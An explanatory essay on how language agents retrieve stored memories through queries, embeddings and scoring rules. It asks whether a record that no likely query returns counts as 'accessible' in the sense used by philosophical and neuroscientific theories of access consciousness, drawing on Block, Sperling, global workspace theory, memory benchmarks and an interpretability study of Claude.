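# Retrieval queries and the accessibility of stored memory in language agents

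## How a language agent searches its memory

A language agent is a computer program built around a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text. The program gives the model a task, a place to keep records, and usually some tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. It then runs the model repeatedly, so that one piece of work can continue over many steps or many weeks. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), the model processes information, and the program around it turns that processing into the coherent behaviour of an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language agents when they run with tools and a memory.

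The model brings general knowledge from its training, but it does not itself keep anything from one conversation to the next. Anything particular to this user or task has to be in the context window, the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, mentions windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The larger holds several novels' worth of text, which is still less than some users accumulate in chats, files and e-mail. Filling the window has drawbacks even when everything fits. Anthropic warns that long instruction files use up context and make the model follow them less reliably.

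A language agent keeps most of its past in a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the context window. A stored record can have no effect for months, until something, usually a search, copies it into the window. The search needs a query, and something has to supply that query. One can ask whether a record still counts as accessible to the agent if no likely query would return it. This is a question about function, close to what philosophers discuss as access consciousness, and answering it would leave open whether any agent has experiences.

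### Embeddings, scores and the cut-off

Most memory search compares meanings by way of embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, after training that gives texts with related meanings similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two texts are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

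$$\text{similarity}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the query and $m$ is the embedding of a stored record. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The program computes an embedding for each record when it stores the record. When a query arrives, the program computes an embedding for the query, scores the records against it, and puts the $k$ highest-scoring records into the context window. This is called top-$k$ retrieval. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent memory, tested systems with embeddings of 384 and 3,072 dimensions. Its simplest baseline retrieved five of 487 records, each of which was one turn of conversation, and two of the more elaborate systems retrieved ten. Some systems also set a minimum score, which excludes poor matches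 even when there is room for them.

Embeddings are not the only way to score. An older method, BM25, counts the words that query and record share and gives more weight to rare ones. Other systems link records in a graph and follow the links. Li and colleagues write the general pattern in two lines:

$$\hat{M} = \text{Retrieve}(M; q, \theta), \qquad a = \text{LLM}(q, \hat{M})$$

The retriever uses the query $q$ and its own settings $\theta$ to select a subset $\hat{M}$ of the whole store $M$. The language model then produces the answer $a$ from the query and that subset. This order matters because the language model, which has the broad knowledge of the world, receives only the memories that the retriever has already selected.

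### The scoring rule of 2023

The best-known rule for choosing records comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues filled a simulated village, Smallville, with 25 characters, each run by a language model. Every character has a "memory stream", a running list of observations in plain English, such as "the refrigerator is empty". The whole stream did not fit into the context windows of the time, and Park and colleagues thought it would distract the model anyway. They also tried giving the model a summary of all of a character's experiences, but when they asked one character what she was passionate about, she gave a bland answer about events and cleanliness in a café. She gave a specific answer when her prompt held a selection of relevant memories instead.

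To make the selection, the program scores each memory as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is highest when the program has just retrieved the memory, and is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time after that, which halves it in a little under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns once, when the memory enters the stream. For example, tidying a room got 2 and asking someone out on a date got 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and the query's. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, sets every weight $\alpha$ to 1, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

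Two of the three terms do not depend on the query, so a serious or recent event can be retrieved even when it resembles nothing in the present situation. A memory that no query has returned for three weeks keeps only about 8 per cent of its recency score before rescaling, which makes it even less likely to be retrieved next time.

The queries came from two sources. When one character noticed another, the program filled in a template, written by its programmers, that asked what the relationship between the two was. A father who saw his son walking in the garden retrieved, through this query, the fact that the son was composing music and liked to walk while he thought about it. The model wrote the other queries, so models have been writing queries for as long as the rule has existed. Two or three times a day, the program gave the model the hundred latest records and had it pose three general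 questions about them, and each question became a query.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, most retrieval-based memories still use this rule. That is probably too strong, since two of the systems Li and colleagues tested, Mem0 and A-Mem, ranked records by cosine similarity alone. The rule's influence is clear in simulations of social life. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps importance ratings, a weighted score and a query that depends on the situation. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, keeps recency and importance but broadens the third term, so that a memory can match by keyword, meaning, or place and time.

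The formula has changed less than everything around it. Context windows have grown, so a program can keep a fair amount of memory in them permanently, and models now use search tools in the middle of a task.

### Who chooses the query

In the simplest arrangement, the program uses the incoming message as the query and adds the results to the context window before the model starts. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) offers this as a component called PreloadMemoryTool. Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK* describes an agent that retrieves memories at the start of each turn and places them in its system instruction, the standing text at the head of the window. docs.rs' *adk-rs 0.6.0* documents an independent Rust version of the kit, which uses the user's input as the query and adds up to a fixed number of entries. The query is therefore in the user's words, but the user chose them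 to get an answer rather than to search memory.

In a second arrangement, the model writes the query. The program offers a search tool, and the model uses it by producing a tool call, a structured request that the program carries out. Google's *Class LoadMemoryTool* documents such a tool in the same kit, a function that takes a query string supplied by the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude also searches past chats through tool calls. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had Claude list these tools and found two. One searches past conversations for relevant material, and the other fetches recent chats by date, without using a similarity score.

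An agent can also search its memory by opening files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory and an automatic instruction to check it before doing anything else. The model receives a list of file names and sizes, then requests files to read. The query is a path that the model chooses by file name, with no embedding and no cut-off at $k$. Retrieval therefore depends heavily on what the model named the file when it wrote it.

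The third arrangement needs no query. A short profile of the user or the project stays in the context window from the start, and the model reads it along with every message. At the beginning of each session, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions that people write. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of MEMORY.md, an index of notes that the model writes for itself. An older memory feature of the Claude assistant, which Anthropic still provides on its Enterprise plans, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new conversation outside a project. In these cases, a person or a model chose what to write down earlier, without knowing which questions would come.

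ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that works through many conversations and synthesises a "memory state" to give later chats context, which sounds like a profile. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, though it does not search a user's history every time. That document does not specify whether the model or another component words the search. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends the explicit list of saved memories for anything users want the assistant "to always keep in mind", which amounts to the third arrangement.

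Mixtures like this are common. Claude Code keeps its index in the model's context and leaves the detailed notes on disk, one file per topic, until the model opens them. A single fact may therefore have one line in the index, while the model has to search for the details.

### The cat and the lilies

OpenAI illustrates its chat-history feature with a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. A similarity search should find this memory easily, because food and lunch are close together in any embedding. Li and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user mentions owning a cat and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. The cat should change the answer because many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the question doesn't mention animals or poison. The veterinary knowledge that connects the two appears in neither text. It is a bridge,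 meaning background knowledge that links a stored fact to a request it does not resemble.

Suppose the store holds four records and the retriever keeps the two highest-scoring ones ($k = 2$). The similarity scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern Li and colleagues describe.

| Stored record | Query: "Would lilies make a good centrepiece?" | Query: "Does the user keep a cat?" |
|---|---|---|
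| The user likes fresh flowers on the table. | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| The user is giving a dinner on Saturday. | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| The user painted the dining room green. | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| The user owns a cat. | 0.14 | 0.83 |

With the user's own message as the query, the retriever puts the records about the flowers and the dinner in the context window but leaves out the one about the cat. The model could then recommend lilies for Saturday, although they are poisonous to cats. Raising $k$ to 3 adds the colour of the dining room. At $k = 4$ the cat record is included, but only because the retriever is returning the whole store, which it can't do with 487 records and a cut-off of five. The other terms of the 2023 rule would not help much either, because the cat record's recency score has been decaying since the user made the remark, and owning a pet would score much lower for poignancy than a break-up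 or a college acceptance.

In the second column, the query is "does the user keep a cat?", and the same search over the same store ranks the record about the cat first by a wide margin. This shows that neither the record nor the retriever is at fault.

A model that writes its own queries could in principle search for the user's cat, but it would already have to be thinking of cats. It could as easily search for the user's taste in flowers or plans for the table, and the embeddings of those queries would be close to that of the original message. Li and colleagues argue that even a shrewd question, about what might make lilies dangerous for this user, would return nothing useful, because no stored record resembles it either. The model may be somewhat more likely to find the record if memories are stored as files instead of embeddings, since a file name such as "pets" in a directory listing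 could prompt it to make the connection before it opens any file.

A profile avoids the difficulty if it mentions the cat. The model would then read "owns a cat" and "lilies" together, and in Li and colleagues' tests, a model with both texts in view usually drew the right conclusion. But whoever or whatever wrote the profile would have had to decide to include the cat weeks earlier, before anyone mentioned flowers.

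When the question about lilies reaches the agent without such a profile, the cat record is still intact in its store. There is a short query that would return the record, but searching with the user's message does not. Was the record accessible when the user asked the question?

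## What accessible and accessed mean in theories of consciousness

Philosophers have argued over a close relative of this question since the 1990s, though their examples were letters flashed on a screen and patients with brain damage. The argument starts from a distinction between two things people mean by "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience: what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Access consciousness is a matter of what a mind is ready to do with a piece of information. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, defines it roughly as follows. A mental state is access conscious if, in virtue of one's being in that state, a representation of its content is

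1. poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. poised for the rational control of action, and
3. poised for the rational control of speech.

The three conditions together are sufficient, but Block doesn't think the one about speech is necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He still thinks that what a person can report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

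Access consciousness is a functional notion. A state is access conscious because of what a representation of its content does in a particular system, so a thought can be access conscious at one time and not later. Block compares this to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it, even if nothing is wrong with the car.

The notion of access is functional, so one can apply it to a machine without deciding whether the machine feels anything. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argue that access is one of two conditions that consciousness requires, not a type of consciousness. They mention that an AI system could have access to its own internal states without being conscious. They also explain that "access" means that information in some subsystems is available to others, and need not imply a little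 person inside who does the accessing.

### How ready is "poised"?

The definition depends mostly on the word "poised". Block explains in a footnote that it means "ready and waiting", and adds that to be poised to attack is to be on the verge of attacking. This is a much stronger condition than being able to attack if necessary.

Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains why the definition uses the stronger word "poised". A man who sees a Tintin book on the floor is disposed to pick it up if he wants it and to say it is there if somebody asks. Almost every belief, intention and perception brings dispositions like these, so if the definition required only a disposition, almost every one would be access conscious all the time. Someone who knows that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal is disposed to say so even while she is chopping onions, but she is not on the verge of saying it.

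Some critics thought even "poised" was too weak. Stoljar discusses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who imagines picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind also works on some philosophy. He can turn to the philosophy whenever he likes, and the rest of his reasoning may already be able to draw on it, but those thoughts seem to be unconscious until he turns to them. Partly in response to objections like this one, Block replaced "poised" in 1997 with the idea that a representation is globally broadcast, meaning that the brain sends it to many of its systems at once. *Two neural correlates of consciousness* (Block, 2005) calls the receivers "consumer" systems and lists memory, reasoning, planning, decision-making and the voluntary direction of attention among them.

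Stoljar doubts that this helps, since a representation that is broadcast "for free use" is still one that the systems can use, whether or not they do. He would keep "poised" and add a requirement of attention. On his account, a state is access conscious when a person attends to its content enough to go from being merely disposed to act on it to being poised to do so. Attention comes in degrees, and he allows that poise may too.

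The cat record would pass only the weakest of these tests. If the user asked whether they had any pets, the agent would probably find the record and say yes, so the agent has something like a disposition to use it. But nothing has broadcast the record, nothing is attending to it, and the agent is not about to mention a cat.

Block's footnote adds a further restriction, prompted by the philosopher Paul Horwich. Suppose an unconscious state causes an access-conscious state with the same content. Read literally, Block's definition would also count the unconscious state as access conscious, because the content gets used in virtue of that state. Block doesn't want to count a state that can have this effect only by way of another state, though he declines to say exactly what "in virtue of" should mean. Retrieval in a language agent is nearly the same. The program copies a record from the store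 into the context window, and only the copy influences what the model writes. If the restriction applies to agents, the copy might be access conscious, but the record on the disk never is, even after a successful search.

### Sperling's letters

Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) returns to an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report: high for the top, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. People could now name all or almost all of the letters in that row.

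People could not know in advance which row they would have to name, so information about nearly all twelve letters must have outlasted the display, at least briefly. But that information was lost once they used it. Block notes that after people had named the letters in one row, they could usually name no others. Sperling got the same results whether the display lasted 15 milliseconds or 500.

Later experiments used a longer interval. In a 2003 study that Block describes, Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second display in which a line pointed to one rectangle. People had to say whether that rectangle had turned. They could keep track of about four rectangles. When the pointer appeared during the blank instead, up to a second and a half after the rectangles had vanished, they could keep track of between six and seven.

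Block uses these results to argue that people experience more than they can access. He also makes a concession that is more useful for the study of memory. He writes that any one of the items is accessible "if properly cued", and that in this sense all of them are. But people cannot access all of them together, because accessing a few somehow erases or overwrites the rest. He sees no point in arguing about which sense of "accessible" is right.

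The two senses differ in the order of their quantifiers. Let $A(i)$ mean that the person accesses letter $i$, and let $\Diamond$ mean that some cue would make this happen. Then, allowing for the odd letter that people miss, Sperling's results support the statement on the left but not the one on the right:

$$\forall i\; \Diamond A(i) \qquad\qquad \Diamond\, \forall i\; A(i)$$

For every letter there is a cue that would bring it out, but there is no cue that would bring out every letter.

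A language agent's store is similar. A retriever that returns five of 487 records can't return them all at once, but it would return almost any record if the query were that record's own text, since the similarity would then be 1. The cues are very different, though. Sperling's tone indicated a position, so the experimenter could choose it, and the subject could follow it, without knowing which letters were there. The query that found the cat record was "does the user keep a cat?", which nobody would think to ask without already having cats in mind. The nearest thing an agent has to Sperling's tone is probably a tool that fetches past chats by date. "Properly cued" covers both kinds of cue, although only the kind that describes the record's content requires a guess at the answer.

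The agent also has an advantage. The trace of the letters fades within about a second, whereas a database record will still be there next month, and the agent can search the database any number of times.

### Three sets and three strengths

The best-known scientific account of access is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) presents a version in which the brain contains many specialized processors that work in parallel and unconsciously. In this version, neurons with long-distance connections form a workspace through which one processor's information can reach the others. Information enters the workspace when attention amplifies and sustains the corresponding neural activity. Dehaene (2026) still presents the theory in his lectures at the Collège de France.

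Dehaene and Naccache divide the information in a nervous system into three sets:

- **$I_1$** is permanently inaccessible. The brainstem's control of blood pressure may be an example, since no amount of introspection reveals it.
- **$I_2$** is in contact with the workspace, and would become conscious if the person attended to it.
- **$I_3$** is what the workspace has mobilized at this moment.

They suggest that people feel they have seen all of Sperling's letters because $I_2$ contains a large amount of information, while the few letters people can report are the ones in $I_3$. Block calls information in $I_3$ accessible in the narrow sense, and information in either $I_2$ or $I_3$ accessible in the broad sense. He prefers the narrow sense because attention can also amplify representations that everybody agrees are unconscious, which makes the broad sense too inclusive. This is a reason not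 to use broad accessibility as the test of what a person experiences, but it doesn't rule out the broad sense when the question is only which memories a system can use.

In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Phillips (2018) describes an "access hypothesis", on which a state is conscious only if its content is directly available for a wide range of tasks, such as reporting, reasoning and acting. "Directly" means that the person can exploit the content without further processing. A stronger version requires that the person actually be exploiting the content, and a weaker one drops "directly". Phillips puts these forward as conditions on experience, but they work equally well as three strengths of access.

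| Strength of access | In Sperling's experiment | In Dehaene and Naccache's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Actually exploited | The letters the person is naming | Part of $I_3$ |
| Directly available | The four or so letters the person is holding in mind | $I_3$ |
| Indirectly available | Nearly all twelve letters, until the trace fades | $I_2$ and $I_3$ |

Phillips doesn't think Sperling's experiment shows whether experience requires information to be accessed or only accessible. For the sake of argument, he grants that a large, short-lived store holds the letters and that a cue transfers some of them to a smaller, steadier one. But one can accept all of that and still deny that the letters in the large store were ever consciously experienced. Only the claims about information matter here, and he grants those, so whether the uncued letters were experienced can stay undecided.

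### What counts as further processing

Block also describes information in the workspace as available "without further processing", and he uses blindsight as an example of what this phrase rules out. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter shows an X or an O there and insists on a guess, some of these patients are usually right. The information is in the brain and affects what they say, but Block denies that it is accessible, because the patient must go through the extra process of guessing to get it out.

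Block explains in his earlier paper that the patient cannot use the presence of the X as a premise until he has heard and believed his own guess, and Block regards that belief as a new and distinct state. The patient also does nothing with the information unless somebody prompts him. Dehaene and Naccache likewise stress that patients may point very accurately to objects in the blind field when an experimenter makes them try, but never begin such an action on their own.

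Block then imagines a "superblindsighter", who has learned to prompt himself to guess whenever he likes. The knowledge that there is an X pops into his thoughts, although he still has no experience of seeing one. Block counts the superblindsighter's visual information as access conscious. In a note, he says the real blindsight patient has poor access, the superblindsighter has medium access, and people with ordinary sight have really high-quality access.

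This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 wording. A guess is an extra process whether the experimenter or the patient starts it, so if guessing disqualifies the patient's information, it ought to disqualify the superblindsighter's too. Perhaps with enough training the guess stops being a separate step. But the earlier paper seems to give a lot of weight to who starts the process, and agents differ in this respect. An agent that searches its memory only on instruction is like the ordinary patient, while one that decides for itself when to search is more like the superblindsighter. It has a handicap, though, because the superblindsighter, unlike the agent, can always ask himself what is in his blind field without any idea of the answer.

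### The direct-availability argument

These definitions suggest a short argument about the memory of language agents:

1. Information is access conscious only if it is directly available, that is, usable without further processing.
2. An agent can use a record in its store only after something has supplied a query, the retriever has run a search, and the model has read the result.
3. Those steps are further processing.
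4. Therefore a record in the store is not access conscious before the agent retrieves it.

The requirement of direct availability is partly a choice. Block does not count the patient's guesses as access, but he says "there is no right or wrong here", since access comes in various degrees and kinds and he has picked the notion his argument needs. A reader with other purposes could pick a weaker notion.

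It is not obvious whether a search counts as "further" processing. Sperling's subjects had to move their attention to the right row and identify the letters. A language model has to perform a very large calculation on the text in its context window before it produces a single word. If every calculation counted, nothing would be directly available, not even the text in the context window. The amount of calculation can't be what matters either, because a search takes far less of it than writing a single token. Comparing a query with 487 records, each with an embedding of 3,072 numbers, takes about one and a half million multiplications, whereas a large model performs billions of operations for each token it writes.

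A better reason for treating the search differently is that it determines whether the information reaches the model at all. The model processes everything in its context window each time it produces output, even if it doesn't always use it well. A search, by contrast, isn't guaranteed to return the cat record, and it didn't when the query was the user's question about lilies. If "further processing" means a step that selects only some contents, the search clearly qualifies. But so does the shift of attention that picks out a row of Sperling's letters, which is presumably why Phillips treats the uncued letters as at most indirectly available.

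The premise about queries and searches is true of records in a store, but not of a profile that stays in the context window. Some programs run a search automatically before the model starts, which might seem to be an objection because the model then has nothing further to do. Whether it is one depends on which system is meant, since access is relative to a system. The store is external to the model, but the search is internal to the whole agent, much as remembering is internal to a person. On either view, the record doesn't affect the answer until the search has returned it.

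The argument seems sound, at least on that reading of "further processing", but it applies just as well to people. The woman chopping onions needs some process of recall before she can use her knowledge of Lisbon, so that knowledge is not access conscious either. Stoljar would accept this result, since he defends "poised" because it excludes beliefs that are merely in the background. Still, it means that an agent's stored records have the same status under this argument as most of what anybody knows.

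The argument also doesn't settle whether the cat record was accessible. Nobody would call the woman's knowledge of Lisbon inaccessible merely because she wasn't thinking about it. "Accessible" in that everyday sense is closer to Phillips's indirect availability, which the argument doesn't address. Any important difference between the two cases is in what triggers recall. Asking the woman for the capital of Portugal will normally bring "Lisbon" to mind, whereas asking the agent about lilies did not bring up the cat.

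### Where the cat record belongs

Dehaene and Naccache's scheme should have a place for the record, since its three sets are meant to cover everything from permanently inaccessible information to conscious information. If the context window counts as the workspace, which is open to dispute, the record is clearly not in $I_3$. It would most naturally belong in $I_2$, with the letters that Sperling's subjects could have reported if they had heard a different tone.

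However, those letters were already active. Dehaene and Naccache hold that attention can amplify information only if the neurons representing it are firing and have two-way connections with the workspace. Block similarly distinguishes active memory, which lasts only as long as the firing does, from structural memory, which consists of changes to the neural hardware such as stronger synapses. A stored record is much more like structural memory, because it is a line of text and a list of numbers on a disk, and nothing happens to it between searches.

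During a search, the retriever compares the cat record with the question about lilies and, in the invented example, gives it a score of 0.14. The score contains no information about cats, and the retriever discards it when the record ranks too low to be retrieved. Although one could describe the comparison as a brief contact between the record and the rest of the system, the model never receives a faint signal that it could amplify by attending to it.

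That leaves $I_1$, where Dehaene and Naccache appear to put latent information. They exclude "strengthened memory traces" from the contents of consciousness, along with the brain's wiring, and predict that representations that fail the requirement of activity will be permanently inaccessible. But the cat record isn't permanently inaccessible, because the right query brings its information into the context window in a fraction of a second.

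The same difficulty arises for human memory. Dehaene and Naccache include long-term memory circuits among the five kinds of system that take part in the workspace, and say these circuits can reinstate the workspace's past states. Their position is consistent if one distinguishes a memory trace from its content. A pattern of synapses never becomes conscious, but it can produce new activity with much the same content as before. The three sets then classify the information that is active at a given moment, along with some that can never be active. They don't distinguish traces that could produce such activity from those that couldn't, or specify the conditions under which a trace would produce it.

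In an agent, the separation between trace and content takes an odd form, because the trace is itself a text and retrieval copies it word for word, leaving the original in place. Mobilization in the brain, as Dehaene and Naccache describe it, makes information available to the other processors in its original format, without copying it or needing to represent it again elsewhere.

The obvious repair is to add a fourth set, for latent information that some process could reinstate. It would include the cat record and nearly everything that a person remembers but isn't thinking about. This set is wider than what the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone call "available" only in that it leaves the manner of reinstatement open. Their word covers whatever is in memory, while Block uses "availability" for readiness to be used. But almost any record would belong to the fourth set, because a query consisting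 of the record's own text would return it. To call the cat record accessible in a more demanding sense, we would have to specify which queries count, a problem Sperling didn't face because he chose the tones himself.

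## Whether entering the context window is enough for access

Before deciding which queries count, we need to know where a query has to take the record. The obvious answer is the context window, since that is where a retriever puts what it finds. But a person can have a page open in front of her and fail to take in one of its lines, and something similar may happen to a model. "Accessed" could mean any of three things:

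1. The record is in the context window.
2. The model represents the record's content in a form that it can report and reason with.
3. The record changes what the agent says or does.

The third needs tightening. Let $m$ be the record about the cat and $\hat{M}$ the set of retrieved records that includes it. A natural test is to run the model with and without $m$, and see whether the probabilities of its possible answers $a$ differ:

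$$P(a \mid q, \hat{M}) \neq P(a \mid q, \hat{M} \setminus \{m\})$$

Taken literally, this test is much too easy to pass, because almost any extra text in the window shifts the probabilities a little. The change also has to be appropriate given the record's content, as when a record that the user owns a cat leads the agent to warn them about lilies.

| What happens | In the window | Open to report and reasoning | Changes the answer |
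|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses the record, and the agent recommends lilies. | No | No | No |
| The record is one line of a long profile, and the agent recommends lilies without considering the cat. | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The agent considers the cat, but recommends the lilies because the user said they were silk. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent warns the user about the cat. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

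The silk lilies example counts against the third candidate. The agent used the fact about the cat as a premise and found that it made no difference to the answer, so it would be odd to say that the agent had not accessed the fact. Access therefore doesn't require a changed answer, though a changed answer is good evidence of access.

The long profile is the harder case. If models reliably took in everything in their context windows, there would be little point in distinguishing the first two candidates, because they would never differ in practice.

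### Models with the whole conversation in view

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of remarks like those about the cat and the lilies. In one example, a user says that she is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, she asks whether to start a television series that everyone is talking about. Her question doesn't mention the exam, but a good answer depends on it.

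To build the pairs, the researchers had language models write two-line dialogues in which a speaker reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. People discarded the dialogues that were not worth remembering. The models then wrote later remarks by the same speaker, set at least a week afterwards. The researchers told them to avoid the earlier nouns and verbs and to create a link that people could recall but a similarity search could not find. They removed any pair that still scored high on BM25 or embedding similarity. Annotators checked that a helpful reply to the later remark needed the earlier one, and the researchers added the remaining pairs to long conversations from LoCoMo, an existing benchmark of factual questions about dialogue.

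| Set-up | Factual questions (LoCoMo) | Linked remarks (LoCoMo-Plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.78 | 26.06 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 62.99 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o with the A-Mem memory system | 59.64 | 17.20 |
| GPT-4o with the Mem0 memory system | 57.24 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o with the five best matches by embedding | 45.32 | 15.55 |

The first two rows matter most here because those models had the whole conversation in the window, so no retriever could miss the earlier remark. They still failed on about three pairs in four. GPT-4o scored only four to six points lower when it had a memory system instead of the whole conversation.

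Length is part of the explanation. Li, Guo and colleagues varied the number of turns in the conversation. As the conversation grew longer, scores on the linked remarks collapsed, while scores on questions about single, localised facts held up. A long conversation evidently didn't stop the models from finding a fact when asked for it directly.

The wording of the later remark also matters, more than that of the earlier one. One speaker says openly that he has given up sugary drinks since his cousin's diabetes diagnosis. Months later he says that he barely recognises the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. This isn't a question, and it is not obvious how a model should respond. A second language model judged the replies, marking them correct if they acknowledged or adapted to the earlier remark and wrong if they were generic. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of two human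 annotators (0.80 and 0.82, against 0.90 between the two people), but the rule is strict. Another speaker's boss shouted at him over a mistake, and weeks later he mentions that he has redesigned the workflow to prevent it. A tactful friend might remember the shouting and choose not to bring it up. Some of the low scores may therefore be cases like the silk lilies, where a model has a fact but its reply doesn't show it.

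The remaining possibility is that a model finds the earlier remark but fails to see what follows from it. The scores don't distinguish this from never finding the remark. Asking the model about the remark after it replies could distinguish them, since a right answer would show that the fact was accessible. In the *Keep It InMind* tests, models with both texts in view usually drew the right conclusion, which is evidence against a general inability to apply such facts.

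The results are good evidence that a text can be in the context window without being reflected in the answer. But all the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens now.

### A workspace inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has taken in a line that it doesn't mention, so one has to examine the model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did so in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studying several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were looking for something like access consciousness, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

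A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, an activation, which every layer reads and updates. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $L$ be the final layer. The researchers measured how a small change in it would alter the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

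$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all prompts and all tokens } t \text{ and } s \text{ with } s \geq t$$

A matrix of derivatives like this is a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally poised to say, rather than what it happens to be saying in one context.

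Each word in the vocabulary thus has a direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

By construction, the J-space should have something to do with speech. The surprise was how much else depended on it. The researchers tested five properties:

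- **Report.** They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said rugby.
- **Control.** Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly with "orange" in its J-space.
- **Reasoning.** Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model had "spider" in its J-space, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping in "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind worked on 70 per cent of two-step questions.
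- **Flexible use.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over a wider range of topics, the same sort of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.
- **Selectivity.** With "French" in place of "Spanish", the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when it had to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.

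The last result is another reason not to equate access with an effect on behaviour. The information that the passage was in Spanish appropriately shaped every word of the continuation without going through the representation that the model used for reports. Gurnee and colleagues compare such cases to blindsight.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, the two neuroscientists whose three sets of information were described earlier. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they accept the main parallels with their own theory: the contents of the J-space are reportable, they are a small selection from what the model represents, and many parts of the network can read them.

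Dehaene and Naccache have doubts about how information gets in and how it stays there. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either ignites widespread activity or dies away, and they think the study has not fully shown this in a language model. A later experiment came close by blending two country names into one ambiguous input. The early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations switched abruptly to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also think 25 concepts is a lot, since human working memory holds three or four items, though they suspect many of the 25 are facets of a single idea. The brain also sustains its contents with loops of activity, while a language model passes through its layers once for each token and can extend a thought only by generating text and reading it back.

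They add that Claude has no lasting episodic memory, because conversations don't change its weights. A memory store partly makes up for this, but only when a search returns the right record.

According to a second commentary in the collection, by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, the study gives strong evidence that some of the model's representations are open to report and reasoning while others are not. They think it gives weaker evidence that the accessible representations form a single stream, and that it doesn't establish the separate modules that global workspace theory describes. The first of these claims is the weakest, but if it is true, there is a real difference between a record that is merely in the window and one that the model has accessed in the second sense.

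### In the window but not in the J-space

The difference matters because the J-space holds much less than the context window. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 unrelated words and looked at the J-space after each word. At any point, it held only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list changed subject, such as from animals to colours, the first few colours displaced the animals. After an agent reads five or ten retrieved records and then a question about table decorations, most of what it read is probably outside its J-space.

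The model can still have information that is absent from its J-space. Through a mechanism called attention, it can draw on its representations of any earlier part of the text, and it can bring information into the J-space when a task requires it. For instance, when the model continued a passage with lines of regular length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there at twenty positions in the text.

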